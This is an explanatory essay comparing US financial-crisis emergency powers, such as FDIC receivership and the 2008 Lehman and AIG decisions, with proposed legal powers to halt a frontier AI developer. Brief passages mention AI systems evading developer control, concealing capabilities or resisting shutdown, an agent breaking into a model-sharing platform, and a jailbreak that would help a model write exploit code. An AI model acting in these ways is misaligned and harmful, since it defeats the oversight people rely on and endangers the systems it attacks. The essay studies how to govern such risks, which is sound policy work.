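# Financial-crisis standby powers as a template for halting a frontier AI developer

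## What a standby power is and what halting an AI developer means

A standby power is a legal power that a legislature grants before a crisis and that officials may use only when they find that stated conditions exist. The United States has several for financial firms. Officials can seize a large failing company under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, lend Federal Reserve money in an emergency to firms that could not normally borrow it, and protect all deposits at a failed bank, including those above the insurance limit. Congress gave these powers roughly their present form after the crisis of 2007–2009, during which officials had to choose, sometimes over a weekend, between rescuing a firm with public money and letting it collapse.

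A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A halt is a government order suspending or restricting the training, deployment or internal use of such a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let federal officials issue such an order. Financial-crisis standby powers are a natural place to look for a template, since their drafters also had to let officials act against one company within days and on incomplete evidence. But those powers rest on facts about banks and money that may have no counterpart in AI.

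### How a run destroys a financial firm

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on any day and lends the money out for years. Its loans are illiquid, meaning that selling them today brings in less than the present value of their future payments. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives an example with 100 depositors who each put in $1. The bank invests the $100 in an asset that returns $1 per unit if the bank sells early and $2 if it waits. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and $1.813 to anyone who waits. Normally 25 people need their money early. The bank sells 32 units to pay them, the remaining 68 grow to $136, and the other 75 depositors receive $1.813 each. Cautious savers prefer this to holding the asset themselves because none of them knows beforehand who will need cash early.

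A bank run can start when a patient depositor expects other patient depositors to withdraw. If she expects more than 56.25 percent of all depositors to withdraw, she should too, because staying would pay less than the $1.28 she can withdraw now. If 79 people withdraw, the bank owes them $101.12 and has only $100. A newspaper story that the bank is doing badly can start a run even among readers who know the story is wrong, since they may expect others to act on it. The example simplifies a 1983 model from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, reprinted as Diamond and Dybvig (2000). In that model, the same deposit contract can lead to either calm or a run.

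The assets of Diamond's imaginary bank are sound, but the bank is illiquid, meaning it cannot raise cash in time to meet the demands on it. An insolvent bank has assets worth less than its debts, and would fail even if every depositor left their money in. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) sets out the difference in a short model. Let C be the bank's cash, L its loans, D its deposits, and θ what each dollar of loans eventually returns. The bank is insolvent when θ is below (D − C)/L. If it runs out of cash, a receiver takes over and the loans lose a fraction ρ of their value, for instance because the banker who made them can collect more than a receiver can. A run can therefore make a solvent bank fail whenever θ lies between (D − C)/L and (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L).

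A hypothetical bank has $10 of cash, $90 of loans and $90 of deposits, and a forced takeover would destroy a fifth of the value of its loans. The bank is insolvent if its loans return less than about 89 cents on the dollar, and safe from panic only if they return more than about $1.11. Between those figures, its survival depends on whether depositors expect one another to withdraw their money.

Real banks fail in that middle range less often than the theory might suggest. Milton Friedman held that a run in December 1930 brought down a "perfectly good bank", the Bank of the United States, but later scholars pointed to its heavy real-estate lending and to fraud. Correia and colleagues reviewed about 160 years of American bank failures and concluded that most failed banks were probably insolvent, including those that suffered runs. Their main evidence is that creditors of failed banks historically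 recovered only 75 cents on each dollar of their claims. In the model, an average failed bank could have been solvent only if receivership itself destroyed at least a quarter of the value of its loans. Solvent banks facing a run usually avoided failure by means such as borrowing from other banks, raising new capital, or temporarily refusing to pay out cash.

The distinction matters for the design of emergency powers because lending can save an illiquid firm but only delays the end of an insolvent one. Officials often have to act before they know which they are dealing with, and they now have less time. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) reports that Continental Illinois lost 30 percent of its funding in ten days in 1984, and Washington Mutual lost 10.1 percent of its deposits in sixteen days in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank lost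 25 percent in one day, Thursday, 9 March 2023, and customers had lined up withdrawals of another 62 percent for the next day. It ended that Thursday with a cash balance of minus $958 million, according to the California regulator's closure order, as reported by Fortune (2023). Smartphones only partly explain the speed of the run. Large companies could already move deposits electronically in 1984, and the St. Louis Fed gives more weight to the ties among Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, who knew each other and shared the same investors.

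### Bankruptcy and receivership

An ordinary American company that cannot pay its debts goes to a bankruptcy court. In a reorganization, the existing managers usually keep running the business, and no one else may propose a reorganization plan during the first 120 days. Creditors can object to unusual transactions and vote on the plan if it reduces their claims. Higher courts can review the bankruptcy judge's decisions. An "automatic stay" stops most creditors from collecting during the case. This all takes time because the procedure is meant to get creditors as much as possible and treat them fairly.

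Bankruptcy can do harm when a firm depends on overnight borrowing. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis*, a 2018 report by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, gives several reasons. Many derivatives and short-term secured loans are exempt from the automatic stay, so the counterparties best placed to run can cancel their contracts and sell the collateral at once. Creditors bound by the stay may need the money to pay their own bills. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve when the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of funding in March 2008, feared that its bankruptcy would "lock up the cash of many other creditors, potentially for years". A large financial firm would also need billions of dollars in new loans to keep operating in bankruptcy, and private lenders are unlikely to supply them during a panic.

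Banks have long had a separate system. Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, after more than 9,000 institutions had suspended operations in four years. The authority that chartered a bank normally closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. A receiver takes over a failed firm's assets and powers and pays its claimants in the order set by law. The grounds for appointing one include insolvency, inability to meet withdrawals, and a shortage of capital, so officials can act before the bank misses a payment. Regulators must generally close a bank within 90 days of its tangible equity falling to 2 percent of its assets.

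According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* (2025), the agency, as receiver, assumes the rights of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. It can transfer the bank's assets and debts to a buyer without the consent of any court or contract partner, and it can repudiate contracts it finds burdensome. It generally removes the senior managers without notice or a hearing. Creditors file claims and wait, and judges can review the agency's decisions only in limited circumstances.

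With these powers the FDIC can often seize a bank at the close of business on a Friday and have its branches open under a new owner on Monday. But when a bank is failing slowly for lack of capital, the FDIC may first spend up to 90 days sending staff to the bank, valuing samples of its loans, opening the books to approved bidders under confidentiality agreements and holding a sealed auction. It must then choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. A run leaves far less time for this preparation. The older model is therefore fast partly because supervisors already know the bank and buyers already exist, not only because the law lets the FDIC act without a judge.

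Before Dodd-Frank, this system covered insured banks but not their holding companies or firms such as Bear Stearns. Title II extends much of it to other financial companies.

### The three agencies

The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000 and manages bank failures. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises bank holding companies and some banks. It also acts as lender of last resort, lending against collateral when a bank cannot get cash elsewhere. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act also allows it to lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Treasury is the elected government's finance department, and its Secretary gives an approval that the other two bodies cannot give themselves.

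The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Treasury all acted on Sunday, 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Barr (2023), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate in *Bank Oversight* that the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC unanimously recommended protecting all depositors at that bank and at Signature Bank, and that the Treasury Secretary approved. This allowed the FDIC to guarantee the deposits. The Federal Reserve, with the Treasury's approval, also opened a new lending program for other banks.

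### Five parts of a standby power

Dividing standby powers into five parts makes it easier to compare ones as different as a bank seizure and an order to stop training a model. The trigger is the condition officials must find to exist. The decision-maker is whoever must agree to use the power. The permitted acts are what the government may then do, review is how the decision is checked, and the end date is when the power lapses.

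The systemic risk exception, the power behind the March 2023 deposit guarantee, is a convenient example of a standby power. It lets the FDIC depart from the cheapest way of resolving a failed bank when using that method would endanger the financial system. Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) lists the exception's statutory conditions, which are grouped below.

| Part | In the systemic risk exception |
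|---|---|
| Trigger | The cheapest resolution would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and the FDIC's action would avoid or reduce that harm |
| Decision-maker | The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, on a written recommendation from two-thirds of each of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards |
| Permitted acts | Resolving a bank in receivership at more than the least cost, for example by paying uninsured depositors; a charge on banks must recover any loss |
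| Review | Written reasons; notice to Congress within three days; a later report by the bank's regulator and a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor |
| End date | No calendar limit among the conditions; the power attaches to one receivership |

Every check listed under review either records the decision or comes after it. This favours speed, and so does the trigger. Two accountants could in principle agree on whether a bank's capital ratio is 2 percent, but serious harm to financial stability has to be forecast. Congress accepted the vaguer wording because nobody can list in advance the ways a panic might spread. The drawback, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that officials may have "itchy trigger fingers". In 2023 the two failed banks posed little risk to the economy on their own, and other banks might have survived without the guarantee.

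If a statute defines the permitted acts loosely, officials can use the power more broadly than lawmakers want. None of the first five uses of the FDIC's systemic risk exception, all in 2008–2009, involved a bank in receivership, and officials relied on it for two programs open to healthy banks. In 2010, Congress restricted the exception to banks in receivership.

A well-drafted power also doesn't help if officials hesitate to use it. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank found that the approach was "too deliberative", with staff accumulating evidence while they sought consensus. They had planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did so.

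### What a halt would stop

An order to "stop" an AI developer could apply to at least three activities. Training is the long computation that produces a model or changes an existing one. Deployment makes the model available to people outside the company, through a chat product or a paid interface that connects it to other firms' software. Internal use is the use of the model by the developer's own staff and automated systems, such as testing it, having it write code, or using it to help develop its successor.

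Pausing training, suspending deployment and banning internal use differ in whom they disrupt and in how easily officials can verify compliance. Pausing training is probably the easiest to undo, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one, but it leaves every finished model running. Suspending deployment is easy to observe from outside, but it immediately disrupts customers, including any who have built services on the model, and it cannot recall copies the developer has already published for download. Banning internal use does not disrupt customers, but it is much harder to verify because officials would need access to the company's computers or records. However, if the danger comes from a model running inside the developer's network, suspending deployment alone would not address it.

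A government might need to halt an AI developer within days. Suppose testers find that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, and its developer plans to release it next week. If officials took a month to act, the model would already have reached its users. Or suppose a model already in use inside the company has begun entering outside systems without permission. Each hour it keeps running could add to the damage. Writing an ordinary regulation usually takes many months. A court can issue a temporary order quickly, but only if an existing law gives the government grounds to ask for one.

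The argument for speed applies to only some worries about AI. Harms that build up over years leave time for legislation, and a training run with months to go may as well. Urgent evidence will usually concern one model, which is a reason to halt only its developer. But if a rival is a few weeks from building an equivalent model, the order gains only those few weeks.

Some features of the financial powers depend on facts about finance. The weekend deadline exists because depositors withdraw their money, and a halted developer faces no similar run merely because its model is dangerous. Regulators can measure a bank's capital, however imperfectly, but no measure of an AI model's danger is as widely accepted. The FDIC can make a depositor whole with a payment, but a payment cannot do the same for someone harmed by a model that officials stopped too late. Other features, such as requiring two bodies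 to recommend and a third to decide, or setting a three-day deadline for telling Congress, do not obviously depend on anything specific to banks.

Bank receivership and an AI halt also differ in purpose. The FDIC seizes a bank largely to keep accounts and payments working, whereas officials would order a halt to stop a dangerous model. Much of the receivership process may therefore be irrelevant to the model itself. It could still be relevant to the rest of the company, which may have older, safer models that customers rely on, and staff and suppliers to pay while the order lasts.

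## The 2026 export-control order and the two AI halt bills

Congress has never passed a law for halting an AI developer, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of the most capable models offline. These controls restrict what American companies may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. Six weeks later, House members introduced two bills that would create a standby power to halt AI developers.

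### The June 2026 order

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in early June. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Americans could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline worldwide.

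The government acted because it had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that gets around a model's safeguards. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an essay for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado writes that the jailbreak would have let Fable 5 find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could reproduce it on other models already in use. After two and a half weeks of negotiation, Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Mythos 5 returned only for about 100 vetted American institutions.

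David Sacks, a White House adviser, reportedly said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, while Anthropic said it had never received details of any jailbreak that produced a harmful result. Officials presented their evidence orally, and the two sides settled the matter in private letters. Neither side published a standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government, so other developers can't tell from the episode what kind of discovery would lead to an order or what fix would get it lifted.

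The restriction was also poorly matched to the danger. If a jailbreak gets a model to write attack code, American criminals can use that code as easily as foreign ones. Officials worried about the code could have required Anthropic to block that kind of output until it fixed the problem. Export controls instead let them restrict who could use the model, and the outage was worldwide because Anthropic knew so little about its users.

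British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Maldonado expects customers to split their work among several suppliers and hesitate to build American models into critical operations. She also expects the episode to help Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and no American authority can recall. The outage clearly caused disruption, but it lasted only nineteen days and is weak evidence for these predictions.

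According to Small Wars Journal's summary, Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. The June order had two of the five parts of a standby power, a decision-maker and a permitted act. As far as the public could see, it had no fixed trigger, review procedure or end date.

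### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. Most of the bill concerns routine oversight, such as published safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

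A catastrophic risk, in the bill's definition, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
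- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". A fall in share value does not count as property damage, and lawful activity by the federal government is exempt.

These figures are less objective than a bank's capital ratio because they describe harm that has usually not happened yet. The Secretary has to judge how likely the harm is, and the bill sets no minimum probability. Suppose testers see a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone cause a $5 billion blackout next month, an expected loss of $100 million. One Secretary might call that risk material and another remote, and the definition would not settle which was right. The single-incident rule creates a different problem.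 If a model helped thieves take $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, officials could not count the $2 billion in losses together unless the thefts formed one incident.

It is unclear whether section 8 would have covered the June jailbreak. Help with writing attack code might count as help with a cyber weapon, but the Secretary would also have had to find an impending risk of harm on the required scale. Anthropic could have argued that the help was publicly available because other models gave it too. However, the bill's separate exemption for public information applies only when it is available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Lawyers could argue either way about whether a rival's chatbot makes a dangerous capability "publicly available".

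#### Who decides

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would not need anyone else's agreement to act. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but would also appoint that officer. The systemic risk exception, by contrast, requires three agencies to agree.

A single decision-maker can act faster. But during the first weeks of an order, few people could stop a Secretary who acted on weak evidence or to punish a company the administration disliked. And if the Secretary did not want to act, no other official could invoke the power.

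The bill would at least give the Secretary a source of warnings from outside the company, an advantage similar to one bank supervisors already have. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor that the government licenses. If the assessor determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

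The Treasury has backed another idea from finance, an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for them under government supervision. FINRA is a permanent supervisor, not an emergency power, so an AI version would not replace a halt order, but it might give officials better evidence for one.

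#### How long an order lasts

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time to do so. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary cannot issue another against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

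The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and must make the full finding and set out the facts and reasons in writing. The Secretary must also apply Commerce's methods for judging such risks and attach the results, but only if Commerce has published any. The final order lasts 90 days, so a halt can last up to 135 days before the first renewal. Each renewal adds up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

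The bill does not limit the number of renewals, so a model could stay suspended for years, but the Secretary would have to sign a new justification about four times a year. This puts the burden of justifying a continued halt on the government, whereas an order with no end date would leave the developer to argue for lifting it.

Every order must also state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Anthropic had no published criteria to work towards in June. The Secretary must rescind the order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets the order's criteria or the risk is no longer imminent. A developer can apply for rescission and must get an answer within 14 days.

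#### What an order covers

An order could stop all or part of what a developer does with a model. It could apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, and could depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. The Secretary could therefore have ordered something close to the arrangement that ended the June dispute, with Mythos 5 open only to vetted institutions.

A developer could easily evade a ban on one named model by altering the model slightly and renaming it. Section 8 extends an order by default to any version a developer makes by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It also covers later models a developer trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them.

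The limits of this rule are less clear for outsiders. A rival might have collected thousands of the suspended model's answers and begun training its own model on them. The new model could count as a derived model, but the rival would not be acting together with the developer, so the Secretary would probably need a separate order against the rival.

#### Oversight, penalties and exclusivity

The Secretary must send each order and its basis to four congressional committees within three days, the same deadline that applies to the systemic risk exception. Final orders, renewals and rescissions must also be published, with sensitive details removed. The bill does not require publication of provisional orders, so the public might not learn the official reasons for a halt during its first 45 days. The developer can seek a hearing within Commerce and later go to federal court, but section 8 offers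 no compensation.

Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so one violation could cost it more than twice its daily revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might treat the same fine as a business expense. Its executives would find it harder to dismiss the criminal penalties for willful violations, which are up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

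Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials issued an order on that ground under any other authority, courts could not enforce it and the developer could sue to block it. This rule appears to respond directly to the June episode, but it would apply only if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the government's reasoning. Officials could still use export controls to keep a capability away from foreign rivals and deny that it was, and the developer would then have to persuade a court otherwise.

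### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Two days earlier, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order companies to use that ability.

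Lieu's bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports. It applies only if the operator also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up that had trained a powerful model but sold nothing would therefore be exempt. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no revenue test, so it would still cover the start-up if the training run had passed 10^26 operations.

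| Part | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk; no incident need have happened | A covered incident, such as 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage, resistance to shutdown, concealment or loss of control |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary, after consulting an Under Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
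| Permitted acts | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use | Slow, suspend or shut down a system, or cut off particular users; no power over training |
| Review | Written reasons, notice to Congress, a hearing and limited court review | Appeal to the Homeland Security Secretary within 48 hours, with a decision in five days |
| End date | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | None stated |

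The trigger is the most important difference. FindLaw lists concealing capabilities and evading shutdown among the grounds for an order, alongside deaths and damage. DHS could therefore act before anyone had been hurt, and its thresholds for actual harm are far lower than those in the FRONTIER Act. But an incident must already have occurred outside structured testing. If testers found a dangerous capability a week before release, the Commerce Secretary could act on the test result, while DHS would have to wait for an incident. The June jailbreak would probably not have been enough for DHS either, since the stated concern was Fable 5's capabilities, not an incident it had caused.

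The reporting deadline could be another problem. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which is too long if a model is causing damage every hour. DHS might learn of a serious incident sooner, for example from the victims.

The Kill Switch Act's main advantage is that it would require companies to prepare for a shutdown. A company that receives an order may have copies of a model running in many data centres, and may never have practised turning them all off. Under the bill, it would need to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, and suspend individual accounts or suspicious patterns of use. DHS would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules, and would check that a company had complied with any order. The FRONTIER Act contains no explicit duty to build a shutdown capability, so a Secretary could issue a well-reasoned order that the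 developer could not carry out quickly.

The graduated orders are useful for the same reason. If one customer is using a model to attack hospitals, DHS could have that account closed and leave the rest of the service running. The bill would not let DHS stop a training run, however, and it is unclear whether it covers internal use. It applies only to operators that sell AI systems to outsiders, but its wording may also cover models those operators keep in-house.

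The review provisions are much more limited. The official who issued the order also decides the appeal, and the order stays in force during the appeal. They set no end date for a shutdown and no criteria for lifting one, so the company would have to persuade DHS to reverse itself. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations.

Congress could pass both bills, but the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause overrides any other law that does not expressly refer to section 8. If DHS shut down a model under the Kill Switch Act because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could challenge the order as unenforceable. Adding one sentence to the Kill Switch Act that names section 8 would remove the conflict, but two Secretaries could then halt the same model, under different tests and with no rule about which of them acts first.

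### Arguments over the bills

Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophe and give developers clear rules, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan, quoted by Capitol Releases, warns that Congress must act "before the next major incident". The June order partly supports both arguments, because officials who believed they had an emergency used the law they had, and the developer had no published rules to rely on.

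Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The objection is weakest on who decides, since each bill names one official, though the two bills name different ones. It is stronger on what a shutdown would cover, since it is unclear whether one ordered under the Kill Switch Act would include internal models. It is strongest on when a shutdown would be justified, because "impending" could mean tomorrow or next year, and neither the 50-person threshold nor the $1 billion one helps an official decide.

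Maldonado accepts that Congress should create a clear power but wants officials to try milder measures first. The government would privately tell the developer about a jailbreak, give it a set period to fix the problem, and escalate only if the fix failed. She would reserve a global shutdown for credible risks of catastrophic harm. Section 8 already contains much of this, including notice, a chance to fix the problem, and partial restrictions.

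She would also require officials to show that a capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems before they restrict an American model. If it is available, she argues, a halt does not improve security and pushes users towards models that no American authority can patch or switch off. That is a good reason to compare models before issuing an order, but a strict requirement goes too far, because a model that does the same thing more cheaply or reliably can still add to the danger. Officials might also need weeks to test the alternatives, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

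Maldonado's concern about candour is harder to answer. If a company reports a weakness and the government responds by taking its product offline, other companies have a reason to look less hard for weaknesses or report fewer of them. The FRONTIER Act includes mandatory incident reports, outside assessors and fines to counter this. These would help more with problems an assessor can find independently than with those only the developer's staff would notice.

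Another worry is that the shutdown mechanism itself could fail or be hijacked. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A shutdown mechanism is of little use unless it works in that situation. It also has to resist human intruders, since anyone who seized control of it could cut off every hospital or business that depended on the model. These risks are a stronger argument for strict security rules around the mechanism than for leaving companies without one.

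### Where the bills stand

Neither bill was close to becoming law at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

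The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and in early September the online bill tracker LegiScan listed no later action (*US HB9925*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the original sponsors, had wanted the committee to debate and amend the bill that month. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

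Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves the prospects of further AI legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a halt bill would still need either President Trump's signature or substantial Republican support. Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

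Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The July bill would stop states from imposing new safety-disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers, but her revision would let stricter state laws stand. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. The future of the emergency-order power may therefore depend on a largely unrelated dispute about state law.

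Trahan had not released the revised bill's full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Until she does, the July text is the only complete wording of the bill's emergency-order power.

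## September 2008: Lehman, AIG and the rejected TARP bill

Neither halt bill has passed, so an official who faced a dangerous AI model now would have to use powers written for another purpose. Financial officials were in a similar position in September 2008. Within a week they let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG) with an emergency loan, and asked Congress for authority to spend $700 billion.

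### Lehman's last weekend

Lehman had about $600 billion of assets and funded many of them with repurchase agreements, or repos, which are in effect short-term loans with securities as collateral. In early 2008 it owed more than $200 billion in repos, which it renewed continually. Lenders lent it less that summer, and by Friday 12 September Lehman had almost no cash.

The FDIC could not take over an investment bank, but the Federal Reserve could lend to one under section 13(3), provided the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank that made it. No agency could buy shares in Lehman or guarantee its debts without limit.

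Officials also knew too little about the firm. In *Too Big to Fail*, his testimony as general counsel of the New York Fed, Baxter (2010) says that the New York Fed did not supervise Lehman. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did, and it supervised the parent company only under a voluntary program. In August, federal staff tried to work out whom a Lehman bankruptcy would hurt, but found that they lacked the terms of its derivatives contracts and the names of the firms on the other side. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter *September 2008* describes New York Fed officials as "very reluctant" to ask for the contracts, because the request would send a "huge negative signal". They were still organizing the effort when Lehman ran out of money. An AI regulator without routine access to developers could have the same trouble, because its first request for test results would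 suggest that something was wrong.

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of the big banks on Friday evening that no public money was available. By Sunday they had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's hardest-to-sell assets so that another firm could buy the rest. Bank of America had chosen to buy Merrill Lynch, which left the British bank Barclays as the remaining potential buyer. Barclays would have had to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale closed, and British law required a shareholder vote first. The British regulator declined to waive the vote. Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, later said he had vetoed the deal.

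American officials then wanted Lehman to file for bankruptcy before markets opened, although they had no authority to order it. Lehman's board asked the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, whether he was directing it to file. He said the decision was the board's. When the board asked again, he and Baxter said the government had already made its position perfectly clear. Lehman filed at 1:45 on Monday morning. If officials had issued a formal order, the board could at least have asked a court to examine the order's legal basis.

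### The AIG loan and the dispute over the law

AIG had sent a team to the New York Fed on the same Friday to ask how to get a section 13(3) loan. Its treasurer expected the company to run out of cash within days. On 16 September, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In return the government took about 80 percent of AIG's equity, a condition that its shareholders later challenged in court. Peirce puts the government's total commitments to AIG during 2008 and 2009 at more than $180 billion. Congress has since limited the Federal Reserve's power to rescue a single firm in this way.

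Baxter says AIG and Lehman were treated differently because AIG had enough collateral and Lehman did not. AIG fully secured its loan with share certificates in its retail insurance businesses, which he considered sound. The Barclays deal needed an unlimited, unsecured guarantee, which the New York Fed could not lawfully give. He also argues that lending to Lehman's parent company would have failed, because its creditors would have rushed to protect themselves as soon as it opened on Monday.

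Officials gave this explanation only later. On 23 September Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that the government had declined to commit public funds because investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. On 7 October he cited a lack of collateral for the first time. In 2010 he told the inquiry that only "breaking the law" could have saved the firm, and that he regretted not being more straightforward in his earlier testimony.

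Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, tests the collateral claim against Lehman's accounts. The firm reported $600 billion of assets and $572 billion of liabilities, leaving $28 billion of equity. Other financial institutions thought it had overvalued its property and private-equity holdings by $15 billion to $30 billion. By those estimates, its equity was between minus $2 billion and $13 billion, on the border of solvency. But $115 billion of its debt was not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded payment at once, Lehman would have needed about $455 billion, and it had about $570 billion of assets to pledge as collateral.

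The margin in this calculation is smaller than it seems, because a cautious lender in a panic might have valued the assets a little over 20 percent lower, which would have been too little to cover the loan. Ball's estimate of what Lehman was likely to need is more persuasive. He thinks $88 billion would have kept Lehman running for weeks or months, and Lehman held at least $131 billion of assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility accepted. The Federal Reserve had opened this lending program for securities dealers in March, so it probably did not need a new decision under section 13(3). It let Lehman's New York dealer borrow from the program, but only against assets the dealer had held on Friday, and it refused the London dealer. A week later it admitted the London dealers of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

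The claim that the law forbade any rescue loan is therefore hard to accept. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission observed that the statute did not require full security, and that the Federal Reserve never gave the Commission a written analysis showing that Lehman's collateral fell short. The Federal Reserve's general counsel had concluded that insisting on full security would "undermine the very purpose" of section 13(3).

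A narrower version of the officials' defence is more convincing. They could not lawfully guarantee all of Lehman's trades or put capital into the firm, and if it was insolvent, a loan would only have delayed its failure. A delay might still have helped, because Barclays needed a month or two to organize its shareholder vote and Lehman's executives had begun planning a six-month wind-down. They dropped that plan when they learned that the Federal Reserve would not fund it.

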